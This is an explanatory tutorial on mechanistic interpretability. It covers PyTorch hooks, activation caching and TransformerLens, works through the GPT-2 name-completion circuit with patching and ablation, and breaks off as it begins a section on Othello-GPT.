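# Exploratory coding with hooks, activation caching and interpretability libraries

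## Reading and changing a model's internal activations

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a neural network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can follow. Much of the work is programming. A researcher loads an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), runs it on a short text, and writes a few lines of code, usually in a notebook, to inspect its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The paper sorts the field's methods into observation, which leaves the network unchanged, and intervention, which alters part of the network to find out what that part causes. Researchers can use a programming device called a hook for both.

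### The forward pass

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run from tokens to output scores is called a forward pass. The description below comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

The model begins by looking up a vector, the embedding, for each token. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, made of several heads that work in parallel, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that treats each token position separately. Both parts read the current vector at a position and add their result to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is simply the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have written. For layer *l*, leaving out the normalisation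 steps that rescale the vector before each part reads it:

$$x_{mid} = x_l + \sum_h head_h(x_l)$$

$$x_{l+1} = x_{mid} + MLP(x_{mid})$$

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at each position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the logits at the last position rank the candidates for the next token.

Only the attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ at every position *j*, mixes these vectors into $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and adds $W_O r_i$ to the residual stream at position *i*. The weights *A* are the head's attention pattern, a table with one row and one column per token. Row *i* contains the weights that position *i* gives to itself and to each earlier position. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that many first experiments use, has 12 layers with 12 heads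 each and a residual stream 768 numbers wide.

### A hook in plain PyTorch

Most of these models are built with PyTorch, a programming framework. A PyTorch model is a tree of nested modules, as PyTorch's *Module* page explains. The model contains layers, and a layer contains an attention module and an MLP, so code can refer to each module by its path in the tree. A hook is a function that the user attaches to a module and that PyTorch calls each time the module finishes its computation. The script below attaches three different hooks to the same MLP.

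```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("gpt2").eval()
mlp = model.transformer.h[5].mlp     # layers count from 0

france = tok("The capital of France is", return_tensors="pt")
italy = tok("The capital of Italy is", return_tensors="pt")
saved = {}

def read(module, args, output):
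    saved["mlp5"] = output.detach().clone()

def zero(module, args, output):
    return torch.zeros_like(output)

def replace(module, args, output):
    return saved["mlp5"]

def run(hook, inputs):
    handle = mlp.register_forward_hook(hook)
    try:
        with torch.no_grad():
            return model(**inputs).logits
    finally:
        handle.remove()

run(read, france)       # store the activation
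run(zero, france)       # same text, MLP output set to zero
run(replace, italy)     # Italy text, France activation
```

A hook receives the module, the module's positional arguments, and its output. Its return value determines whether it reads the output or replaces it. `read` returns nothing, so the forward pass continues with the original output, and the script saves a tensor (an array of numbers) of shape 1 × 5 × 768, for one text, five tokens, and 768 numbers per token. `zero` and `replace` return a tensor, which PyTorch uses in place of the real output. In the second run, the MLP of layer 5 adds nothing to the residual stream, but everything earlier layers added remains available to later layers. In the third run, which uses a technique called activation patching, the model processes a sentence about Italy with one component's output taken from the sentence about France. The researcher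 can then compare the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" with those of an unhooked run to see how much that component affects the answer.

According to PyTorch's documentation, changing the input inside a forward hook does not affect the module's computation, because the module has already run. Hooks registered with `register_forward_pre_hook` run before the module, so they can change the input it uses.

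The script calls `detach` to avoid keeping unneeded tensors in memory and `clone` to protect the stored values from being overwritten. PyTorch normally records every operation so that it can compute gradients later, and a stored tensor keeps that record, along with the intermediate tensors it refers to, in memory. `detach` returns a tensor that is not connected to the record. (Under `torch.no_grad()` PyTorch keeps no record, so in this script `detach` is a precaution.) A detached tensor still shares its memory with the original, and a later step of the model could overwrite both, so `clone` makes a separate copy. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026), a study of how language models handle damaged prompts, clones and detaches every captured tensor except in one test. That test compares the true change in a logit with the change that the gradient predicts, so its hook has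 to keep the record and calls `retain_grad()` instead.

`register_forward_hook` returns a handle, and the hook stays on the module until the user calls `handle.remove()`. A forgotten `zero` hook would keep suppressing the MLP in every later notebook cell, with no error message. In the script, the `finally` block removes the hook even if the forward pass crashes.

During text generation, a model normally processes the whole prompt once and then runs again for each new token, with only that token as input. A hook fires on every run. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, copied activations between runs of the Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. The patching hook checks the input length and skips single-token steps, because it would otherwise overwrite the activations of each new token with stored ones from the prompt. It also copies only as many positions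 as the shorter prompt has. Senthil Kumar applied this hook to every layer of four models, using instructions that a model obeyed in one mode and broke in the other. Patching a single component restored obedience more often for instructions about exact form, such as "no commas" (32 to 58 percent of the time on average, depending on the model), than for instructions that call for counting or planning (14 to 40 percent).

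### What a hook cannot reach

A PyTorch hook can access only a module's inputs and outputs. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) lists this among the limits of hooks. The limit matters most for attention, where much of what a researcher wants to see happens inside one module.

Suppose the target is a single head. GPT-2's attention module puts out one vector of 768 numbers per position, and it is tempting to cut this into twelve blocks of 64 and assign one block to each head. That does not work. Elhage and colleagues show that the module's output is a sum over heads,

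$$\sum_h W_O^h r^h$$

and each term in the sum can spread over all 768 numbers, so no block of the output belongs to one head. Senthil Kumar's appendix describes an optional per-head patch that slices the output in just this way, after the multiplication by $W_O$, and any result from it would concern a mixture of heads. (The restoration rates above come from patches to whole attention and MLP outputs, so the problem does not touch them.) The remedy is to attach a pre-hook to the submodule that performs the multiplication, because its input still holds the heads' results side by side.

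Attention patterns are harder to change because the attention module computes and uses them internally. To make chosen heads attend equally to all earlier positions, Garg and Beck temporarily replaced the module's `forward` function instead of using hooks.

### How large a cache grows

Caching means storing the activations of a forward pass so that later code can look them up, and the store is an activation cache. The dictionary `saved` above is a cache with a single entry. Researchers are often tempted to store everything, since they do not yet know which component will turn out to matter. Whether they can depends on a short calculation:

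size in bytes = batch × tokens × width × sites × bytes per number

Here the batch is the number of texts in the run, and a site is a place in the model where a hook stores something. Take GPT-2 small on one text of 1,000 tokens, with 4 bytes per number. Storing one residual vector per layer at every position costs

1 × 1,000 × 768 × 12 × 4 = 36,864,000 bytes,

or about 37 MB. For the attention patterns, each of the 144 heads is a site, and the width is no longer 768. It is the number of tokens, because every position has a weight for every position:

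1 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 144 × 4 = 576,000,000 bytes,

or 576 MB. Doubling the length of a text doubles the first figure and quadruples the second. In GPT-2 small the two are equal at 64 tokens, so on the short sentences of a first experiment nobody notices the difference. On a batch of 32 long texts the residual vectors take 1.2 GB and the patterns 18 GB, which is more than many graphics cards hold.

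With larger models and datasets, researchers have to choose which sites to store. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, used 620 prompts to test whether an irrelevant number in a physics problem shifts a model's confidence in the right answer. They estimated that storing all activations of their two main models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, would take up to 1.57 TB, even with 2-byte numbers. They don't break down that estimate, but they give it as the reason for extracting activations one site at a time. Their main result needed far less storage. It rests on a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations, and this probe uses only the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. By the formula, storing that vector for all 28 layers of Qwen and all 620 prompts takes about 124 MB.

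The easiest way to save memory is to shrink a tensor inside the hook, before caching it. The code in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), which covers a range of vision models, averages over token positions there, so the size of the cache doesn't depend on the length of the input. This works for a probe that needs one vector per image, but not for patching, which needs every position. Garg and Beck keep the full sequence and move it to the computer's main memory, which frees memory on the graphics card but requires a copy in each direction.

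### What libraries add, and who still works without them

The code so far needs only PyTorch and a downloaded model, but a script written for one model can fail on another. GPT-2's layers are at `model.transformer.h`, while the Llama family's are at `model.model.layers`, so a script that uses one path fails on the other model. Some modules also return a bare tensor, while others return a tuple with the tensor first, and `torch.zeros_like(output)` crashes on a tuple.

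Interpretability libraries handle this bookkeeping. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom published in 2022, gives different models a common set of hook points, which are named places where the user can attach a hook. One call returns the logits and a cache indexed by those names. nnsight, another widely used library, lets the user write reads and edits in an ordinary block of code, which it carries out while the model runs. The work these libraries do is easiest to see in a small one, such as the library that *reward-lens* (2026) describes for reward models, the models that score answers during the training of other models. Its adapter for each model family has ten methods, including ones that find the layers and unpack the different output formats. Its `forward_with_cache` call stores activations for only the final token unless the user requests whole sequences. It attaches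 hooks inside a `with` block and removes them when the block ends, so the user doesn't need the `try` and `finally` of the script above.

A library can also handle batching. Texts of unequal length need padding tokens to make a rectangular batch, and a raw hook captures activations for the padding as well as the text. Garg and Beck pad on the left, so the last real token of every prompt is at the same index. A script that pads on the right and reads position −1 will collect padding activations from all but the longest texts, with no visible sign of the mistake.

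Even so, a number of papers from 2026 use raw hooks, and the reasons they give are mostly about which models they can cover. Senthil Kumar avoided both TransformerLens and nnsight so that the same pipeline would run on any Llama-family model from Hugging Face, the main public repository of open-weight models, without a rewrite of the model's code. *The Ignition Index* (2026) uses TransformerLens for GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2, but a raw hook for Huginn-3.5B, a recurrent model that sends its residual stream through the same block of layers repeatedly. The usual Hugging Face option for returning hidden states does not expose the separate passes. A hook fires every time its layer runs, which is a nuisance during text generation, but here it lets a hook on the last layer of the repeated block collect one activation per pass, up to 32 for each input.

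Other papers give no reason for using hooks instead of a library. Mishra and colleagues read their two smaller models through TransformerLens and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model through direct hooks. Garg and Beck use hooks to store and patch activations in two small transformers they trained themselves, and to patch pretrained models. A library would need a new adapter for a custom architecture, though they don't give this as a reason. Their probes on the pretrained models don't need hooks, because the Hugging Face option returns the hidden states. Two stated reasons are not much to generalise from, but both involve a model or family of models that a library did not support without changes.

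Researchers who work without a library have to do their own checks. Before running any experiments, Mishra and colleagues tested whether they could extract activations, whether a patch changed the logits, and whether repeated runs agreed. Qwen and Llama passed all three tests. For the DeepSeek model, they report passes only for log-probabilities and repeatability, not for patching. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes another problem, which arises during training. Some training set-ups save memory by discarding activations and recomputing them when they need gradients. A hook then fires twice on the same text and may count it twice, so the paper's software makes its hooks skip the second pass.

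Libraries that rely on Python hooks can also slow inference. Fast inference systems compile the model into an optimised program, and *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* reports that Python hooks force these systems back onto slower paths. Its tool captures activations with a native PyTorch operation instead. The slowdown hardly matters for a notebook experiment on a handful of prompts. Mishra and colleagues, for example, timed one forward pass of their 7-billion-parameter model at about a third of a second.

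That speed lets researchers work more by exploration than by planned experiment. They guess which component matters, run the model with a hook on that component, and plot the result. They usually revise the guess after seeing the plot and run the model again within minutes.

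## A first TransformerLens notebook: which attention heads complete a name

After the words "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". John occurs twice, so repeating the most frequent name would give the wrong answer. Researchers call this task indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2023) explains the behaviour by a circuit of 28 attention heads in seven classes. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* notebook uses quick, generic methods to look for the same circuit before comparing the results with the paper.

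The notebook's printed numbers come from version 2 of the library. The code below follows the same steps in version 3, which wraps the original Hugging Face model instead of reimplementing it. Larson (2026) announced version 3 in April in *TransformerLens 3.0*.

### Loading the model and checking the tokens

```python
import torch
import plotly.express as px
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

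torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2", device="cpu")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()

frames = [
    ("When John and Mary went to the shops,{} gave the bag to", " Mary", " John"),
    ("When Tom and James went to the park,{} gave the ball to", " Tom", " James"),
    ("When Dan and Sid went to the shops,{} gave an apple to", " Dan", " Sid"),
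    ("After Martin and Amy went to the park,{} gave a drink to", " Martin", " Amy"),
]
prompts, right, wrong = [], [], []
for frame, a, b in frames:
    for answer, giver in ((a, b), (b, a)):
        prompts.append(frame.format(giver))
        right.append(answer)
        wrong.append(giver)

tokens = model.to_tokens(prompts, prepend_bos=True)        # 8 x 15
right = model.to_tokens(right, prepend_bos=False)[:, 0]
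wrong = model.to_tokens(wrong, prepend_bos=False)[:, 0]
print(model.to_string(tokens[0][:, None]))                 # one string per token
```

`boot_transformers` loads the downloaded weights unchanged, and `enable_compatibility_mode` rewrites them into a form that is easier to analyse. Before each part of a transformer reads the residual stream, LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its spread, and applies a learned multiplier and offset to each number. Compatibility mode folds the multiplier and offset into the weights that come next, so LayerNorm only subtracts and divides, and the predicted probabilities stay the same. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, the attributions computed later in this section are wrong on raw weights. The call changes the weights in place, and a second call would process them twice, so it belongs in the same notebook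 cell as the line that loads the model.

Each of the four sentences appears twice, once with each person as the giver. The last line of the script prints the fifteen tokens of the first prompt: a marker for the start of a text, then "When", " John", " and", " Mary" and so on, up to " to". OpenAI did not train GPT-2 with that marker at the start of every text, but the notebook's author finds that adding it often makes the model's behaviour more stable.

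This list is worth reading first because a name with its leading space is a different token from the same name without it, and an uncommon name may take two or three tokens, so no single logit corresponds to it. All the names here are single tokens and all the prompts have the same length. The second mention of the giver is therefore always at position 10 (counting from 0) and the final "to" at position 14, so later plots can average over the eight prompts without mixing different parts of the sentence.

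### One number for the behaviour

```python
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)

def logit_diff(logits):
    last = logits[:, -1]                       # scores for the next token
    rows = torch.arange(len(last))
    return (last[rows, right] - last[rows, wrong]).mean()

clean = logit_diff(logits)
```

`run_with_cache` returns the logits and the activation cache. `cache["blocks.9.attn.hook_pattern"]`, for instance, holds the attention patterns of layer 9. Eight short prompts fit easily in memory. For anything larger, `names_filter` restricts what the library stores:

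```python
wanted = {f"blocks.{i}.hook_in" for i in range(12)}
_, small = model.run_with_cache(tokens, names_filter=lambda name: name in wanted)
```

The function `logit_diff` subtracts the wrong name's logit from the right name's at the last position. This logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. In a separate test sentence about a bottle of milk, "Mary" has a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07 percent, and "John" has 15.35 and 4.54 percent. The difference is 2.74, and $e^{2.74}$ is about 15, as is 70.07 divided by 4.54.

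The measure also excludes much that is irrelevant to the experiment. To write "Mary", the model must first predict a person's name rather than "the" or "her". Anything that raises both names' scores equally cancels in the subtraction, leaving the choice between the two people.

The average over the eight prompts is 3.552, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The values range from 1.72 to 5.77 and follow a pattern not covered in the notebook. In all four pairs, the model does better when the answer is the second person mentioned in the opening clause, with an average of 4.5 against 2.6. These prompts can't separate an effect of position from a preference for certain names, because switching the giver changes both. Four more sentences with the opening names reversed, such as "Mary and John", would separate the two.

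### Splitting the difference by layer and by head

The notebook recommends guessing at the mechanism before running experiments, because a researcher with no hypothesis won't know what to do with the data. It also warns against becoming so attached to a hypothesis that one avoids the experiment that could refute it. It offers two guesses. In the first, attention heads bring all the names to the final position and an MLP then deletes the repeated one. In the second, an earlier component marks John as repeated, which steers a later head's attention away from John, so that the head copies only Mary. MLPs should contribute heavily to the logit difference if the first guess is right, and attention heads should if the second is right.

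Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, the logit difference splits into a sum. Write $x$ for the final residual vector at the last position, $s$ for the number by which the last LayerNorm divides it, $u$ for a name's column in the unembedding matrix and $b$ for a name's constant offset. Then

$$\text{logit difference} = \frac{x}{s}\cdot(u_{right}-u_{wrong}) + (b_{right}-b_{wrong})$$

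and a component that added the vector $c$ to $x$ contributed

$$\frac{c}{s}\cdot(u_{right}-u_{wrong}).$$

Interpretability researchers call this direct logit attribution. Its one approximation is to hold $s$ fixed, even though $s$ depends on the whole vector and would change a little if one component changed.

```python
W_U = model.unembed.W_U
direction = (W_U[:, right] - W_U[:, wrong]).T             # 8 x 768

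def contribution(stack):                                  # components x 8 x 768
    scaled = cache.apply_ln_to_stack(stack, layer=-1, pos_slice=-1)
    return (scaled * direction).sum(-1).mean(-1)

parts, names = cache.decompose_resid(layer=-1, pos_slice=-1, return_labels=True)
by_layer = contribution(parts)

heads = torch.stack([
    torch.einsum("bhd,hdm->hbm", cache[f"blocks.{l}.attn.hook_z"][:, -1], model.W_O[l])
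    for l in range(12)
])
by_head = contribution(heads.flatten(0, 1)).reshape(12, 12)

px.line(y=by_layer.numpy(), hover_name=names).show()
px.imshow(by_head.numpy(), color_continuous_midpoint=0,
          color_continuous_scale="RdBu", labels={"x": "Head", "y": "Layer"}).show()
```

`hook_z` is the point just before the multiplication by $W_O$, where the heads are still separate. (A layer's attention output also includes a constant vector that belongs to no head.)

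An attribution's total should always be checked before anyone interprets its parts. *Add Direct Logit Attribution tool for TransformerBridge* (TravisHaa, 2026), a proposed addition to the library, gives the exact rule that the components' scores sum to the logit difference minus the difference between the two offsets. In GPT-2 the offset favours John over Mary by about 1. This cancels in the average here because each name is the right answer in one prompt and the wrong one in its partner. Projecting the whole final vector onto `direction` gives 3.552, which matches the logits.

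The notebook plots the result at three levels of detail. The running total after each half-layer, called the logit lens, stays near zero until layer 7, climbs almost entirely in the attention part of layer 9, then falls. A line plot of each layer's separate contribution confirms that the attention part of layer 9 helps a great deal, the attention parts of layers 10 and 11 hurt, and MLPs contribute little, which favours the second guess.

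The heatmap has 144 cells, one per head, and only a few stand out. L9H9 (layer 9, head 9) and L9H6 push strongly towards the right name, with L9H9 alone contributing 2.99. Surprisingly, L10H7 and L11H10 push towards the wrong one. By the notebook's estimate, L10H7 makes the wrong name seven times more likely, which would be a contribution of about −1.9.

### Where the heads look

The attention patterns of the strong heads in the heatmap give a first idea of what those heads do. `cache["blocks.9.attn.hook_pattern"][0, 9]` is the 15 × 15 pattern of layer 9, head 9 on the first prompt, and its last row holds the final "to" token's attention weights over all positions. `px.imshow` can draw the pattern, or the circuitsvis package can show it interactively over the text.

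In that last row, the three most helpful and the three most harmful heads attend most to the indirect object, Mary. The helpful heads seem to copy the name they attend to, and the harmful ones lower its score. However, an attention weight identifies only a position, and by layer 9 the vector there may contain a good deal besides the original word. For example, the vector at a full stop may contain a summary of the sentence it ends.

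A larger limitation of direct attribution is that it detects only components that affect the logits directly. L9H9's attention to Mary rather than John must depend on some earlier component, which may contribute nothing in the direction of either name. Finding that component requires an intervention earlier in the model.

### Patching the residual stream

Activation patching uses a clean prompt, which leads to the right answer, and a corrupted prompt, which differs from it in one chosen way and leads to the other answer. Here the clean prompt is "John gave the bag to" and the corrupted prompt is "Mary gave the bag to". Each patch copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run.

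```python
corrupted_tokens = tokens[[1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6]]       # swap within each pair
corrupted = logit_diff(model(corrupted_tokens))

score = torch.zeros(12, 15)
for layer in range(12):
    name = f"blocks.{layer}.hook_in"                      # stream entering the layer
    for pos in range(15):
        def patch(resid, hook):
            resid[:, pos] = cache[name][:, pos]
            return resid
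        out = model.run_with_hooks(corrupted_tokens, fwd_hooks=[(name, patch)])
        score[layer, pos] = (logit_diff(out) - corrupted) / (clean - corrupted)
```

`run_with_hooks` takes (hook-point name, function) pairs, attaches the functions for one forward pass, and then removes them. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, the library does not clean up hooks added outside `run_with_hooks` or a `with model.hooks(...)` block, so the user has to remove those by calling `remove_all_hook_fns()`.

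The last line converts each result to a common scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the clean logit difference is 3.5, the corrupted one is −3.5, and a patch brings it to 1.4. The score is (1.4 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 4.9 / 7 = 0.7. A patch that has no effect scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean logit difference scores 1. A score of 0.5 here means the two names have equal logits. The score falls below 0 if the patch strengthens the corrupted answer, and rises above 1 if it pushes the logit difference past its clean value.

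The sweep takes 180 forward passes and gives a heatmap of layers against positions. In the early layers, only patches at position 10, the second mention of the giver, have much effect. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to position 14, the final "to". Patching the residual stream at the right position for the layer restores almost the whole difference.

The choice of prompts determines many of the values in this heatmap in advance. The two prompts in a pair differ only at position 10. GPT-2's attention reaches only backwards, so positions 0 to 9 have identical activations in both runs at every layer, and patching them must score exactly 0. In the top row, replacing the vector at position 10 turns the corrupted input into the clean one, so that cell must score exactly 1 and all others in the row 0. Any other value in these cells means a bug, which makes them a useful test of the code.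 The experiment's findings come from the remaining five columns, which show information moving from position 10 to position 14 in the middle layers.

### From layers to heads, and into the head

The next step is to find which components move the information between positions. Replacing the outputs of attention parts and MLPs separately takes another 360 runs. Attention parts matter at position 10 in early layers and at position 14 in later ones, with strong effects in layers 7 and 8, where direct attribution had shown nothing. MLPs hardly matter, apart from the one in layer 0. The author suspects that this MLP acts as an extension of the embedding in GPT-2 small whatever the task, but says the evidence is only suggestive.

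Patching one head at a time through `hook_z`, at all positions together, takes 144 runs. Two new groups of heads appear in addition to the late heads found earlier. The first is L3H0, L5H5 and L6H9, and the second is L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10.

Patching `hook_pattern` and `hook_v` separately tests where a head attends and what it passes on, with 144 runs for each. The heatmap of the value patches is hard to read, so the notebook's author makes a scatter plot of each head's value-patch score against its whole-output score, which clearly separates the groups. The values matter for the middle group, while the patterns matter for the early and late groups. After this example, the author advises readers to plot early, often and in different ways.

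The choice of prompts also determines part of this result. The late heads read mainly from the names in the opening clause, where the value vectors are the same in both runs, so patching those vectors can't change anything. The experiment shows only that the difference between these two prompts affects the late heads through where they attend. It doesn't show that their values are unimportant, since the values carry the names if these heads copy names. The result for the middle heads is more informative because they attend to position 10 in both runs but pass on something different each time.

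Together, the plots support a three-step account. The early heads detect at position 10 that the name has occurred before. The middle heads carry this information to position 14. The late heads use it to attend to the other name instead of the repeated one, and they copy that name.

The attention patterns fit, with one oddity. L3H0 attends from the second "John" back to the first, as a head that detects repetition should, but L5H5 and L6H9 attend to the word after the first "John". That is typical of an induction head, which continues repeated sequences by finding an earlier copy of the current token and attending to the token that followed it. To test whether these are induction heads, the notebook runs the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. In the second half, an induction head should attend 99 positions back, a duplicate-token head 100 positions back, and a previous-token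 head one position back. By this test, the three early heads are all induction or duplicate-token heads. GPT-2 small also has many induction heads that play no role in this task, and the author can't explain why.

Together, the sweeps take 972 forward passes on eight short sentences. TransformerLens has ready-made versions of them in its `transformer_lens.patching` module, including one that patches each head's output, queries, keys, values and pattern in a single call.

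### What a high score proves

A score near 1 means that patching this clean activation into a corrupted run is enough to restore the clean answer, but the model may not need it. Patching the corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether it does, and the two directions can disagree completely. *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide by Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda, calls the first direction denoising and the second noising, and stresses that they are not symmetric.

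A toy model with two components, A and B, shows the difference. Each component outputs 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and we patch only A.

| How the output depends on A and B | Denoising: A goes from 0 to 1 | Noising: A goes from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| AND: 1 only if both are 1 | Output stays 0, so A seems irrelevant | Output falls from 1 to 0, so A seems essential |
| OR: 1 if either is 1 | Output rises from 0 to 1, so A seems to do everything | Output stays 1, so A seems irrelevant |

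B gives the same results by symmetry. Under AND, a denoising sweep finds neither component and a noising sweep finds both. Under OR, the reverse is true. The scores are also not shares of the total effect, since A and B both score 1 under OR.

With the notebook's prompts, running the sweep in reverse would add nothing. The corrupted batch is the clean batch with partners swapped, so each patch already happens in both directions, and only the sign of the logit difference depends on which prompt counts as clean. If a denoising patch produces an average of D, the reverse patch produces −D. The reverse patch therefore removes (3.55 + D) / 7.10 of the difference, which equals the denoising score. Nanda explains in *how to think about activation patching* that both runs use the circuit, just on different names. He finds it easier to think about a corrupted prompt with a third person, "John and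 Mary ... Charlie", which contains no repeated name and so doesn't need the circuit.

GPT-2 small has something close to the OR case among its late heads. The notebook tests this by setting the output of L9H9 to zero at the last position, an intervention researchers call ablation:

```python
def silence(z, hook):
    z[:, -1, 9] = 0                            # last position, head 9
    return z

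with model.hooks(fwd_hooks=[("blocks.9.attn.hook_z", silence)]):
    ablated_logits, ablated_cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)
```

L9H9 contributes 2.99 directly, so ablating it should reduce the logit difference from 3.55 to 0.57. In the printed output, it drops only to 2.92. The accompanying text gives 2.99, apparently confusing the result with the head's contribution. Repeating the direct attribution on `ablated_cache` shows where the rest comes from. L10H7, one of the harmful heads, now lowers the logit difference by about 1 less than before. L10H10, which had done little, adds about 0.8, and several other heads add smaller amounts. The final LayerNorm has little effect. It divides by a smaller number once a large component is gone, but this rescales everything by only 4 percent.

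A researcher who started with ablation would have concluded that L9H9 accounts for 0.63 of the 3.55 and might have passed over the most important head in the model. Ablation can also mislead because a head's usual output may be far from zero. Zeroing it can put the rest of the model in a state that no real text produces, and performance then falls for reasons unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations.

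### How the metric and the corrupted prompt change the picture

*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) cites a methodological study by Zhang and Nanda for the finding that patching results can vary substantially with the metric and the method. Simple arithmetic on a single prompt shows how the metric can change the results. If the logit difference is 3.5 for the clean prompt and −3.5 for the corrupted one, we can normalise the same four patches twice, once by logit difference and once by the probability of the right name, computed over the two names alone.

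| Logit difference after the patch | Score by logit difference | Score by probability |
|---|---|---|
| −4.5 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| −1.4 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The first row matters most because it shows that clean activations from a head like L10H7 push the corrupted run further from the right name. This effect appears as a visible negative cell on the logit scale but almost disappears in probabilities, because the right name was already at 3 percent and can't fall much further. A researcher who plotted only probabilities could easily miss the harmful heads.

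The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. Swapping the giver leaves everything else in place, so the experiment doesn't detect components that handle what both prompts share, such as the fact that the sentence calls for a name. That is usually what the researcher wants. Reversing the names in the opening clause would show how the model keeps track of their positions. The study of factual recall that introduced the technique, under the name causal tracing, instead added random noise to the embedding of the sentence's subject. This avoids having to construct a matched sentence but can break the model in unintended ways. Heimersheim and Nanda advise trying a range of corrupted prompts, since each gives different information.

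Abdelsalam and colleagues follow much of this advice on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They wrote 45 sets of short Python functions in which a comment or name sometimes contradicts the code, for instance by referring to even numbers where the code selects odd ones. They made sure each change took the same number of tokens in all four models, and they patched the residual stream in both directions. When the models predicted a function's output, the information that determined the answer was at the changed words in early layers, at a few intermediate tokens in middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in late layers. Information moves between tokens in the same kind of way in the name task, but these models are more than fifty times the size of GPT-2 small.

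### Against the published circuit

The notebook picks out eleven heads before it discusses *Interpretability in the Wild*, and all eleven fit into the paper's classes.

| Heads | Where they act | Class in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| L3H0 | second mention of the giver | duplicate-token head |
| L5H5, L6H9 | second mention of the giver | induction heads |
| L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | final "to" | S-inhibition heads, which turn attention away from the repeated subject |
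| L9H6, L9H9 | final "to" | name movers |
| L10H7, L11H10 | final "to" | negative name movers |

The first pass missed two classes of heads. Backup name movers, such as L10H10, show their role only when L9H9 is disabled. Previous-token heads mark the word after the first "John" as coming after "John", so that the induction heads can find it. That word comes before position 10, and the two prompts are identical up to that point, so patching with these pairs could not have revealed what the previous-token heads do there. A third-name prompt would have the same problem, so the researcher would have to change the opening clause.

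A list of heads that matter is also a weaker result than a circuit. To claim a circuit, a researcher has to show that the listed parts reproduce the behaviour without the normal contribution of the rest of the model. The usual test replaces the signals from all other components with activations from other prompts, averages or zeros, and measures how close the outputs stay to those of the intact model, which is called faithfulness.

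Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness scores identify the better of two circuits. They took the published name circuit, represented as 963 connections between components, and made variants of equal size by swapping some connections for others from outside the circuit. They scored each variant by how closely its output probabilities matched the intact model's, then counted how often it gave the same answer as the intact model on 100 new prompts. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the variant with the higher faithfulness score gave fewer matching answers in 6.1 percent of pairs. This rose to 24.7 percent with averages as replacements and 19.5 percent with zeros. In the misranked pairs with zeros, the higher-scoring variant matched 15 percentage points fewer answers on average. Among circuits that four search algorithms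 found for this and three other language tasks, the higher-scoring circuit was the worse one in 13 to 24 percent of pairs, even with replacements from other prompts.

Geng and colleagues attribute this to the replacements, which give the remaining components inputs that they would never get in the intact model and that some circuits happen to handle better than others. When the team restored selected original signals in 100 reversals chosen for their persistence, 96 disappeared. Their measure of comparison, the count of matching answers, also comes from a model with its other signals replaced, so the study compares two measures of a modified model and can't establish which circuit the intact model uses. It does not undermine the published name circuit, which gave the same answer as the full model 99 percent of the time. The warning is more relevant to someone who extends the notebook to a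 new task with no published circuit and keeps whichever set of heads scores highest under a single kind of replacement.

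## A short notebook project: finding the board state in Othello-GPT

In the name task, a researcher can compare every plot with a published circuit. Othello-GPT had no published circuit when Nanda studied it for about 20 hours over two and a half days. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (Nanda, 2023) reports the result and describes the work in unusual detail, including the steps that failed.

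The model predicts moves in Othello, a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Black and White take turns placing discs. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board.

### A board that only a non-linear probe could find

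In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model is a transformer with 8 layers and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. Its input is a list of moves, with one token for each playable square, and it never receives the board or the rules. On new games, its top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time. To rule out memorisation, the team trained another copy and excluded one of the four possible opening moves from its training games. On games that began with that move, the copy's top-ranked next move was illegal 0.02 percent of the time.

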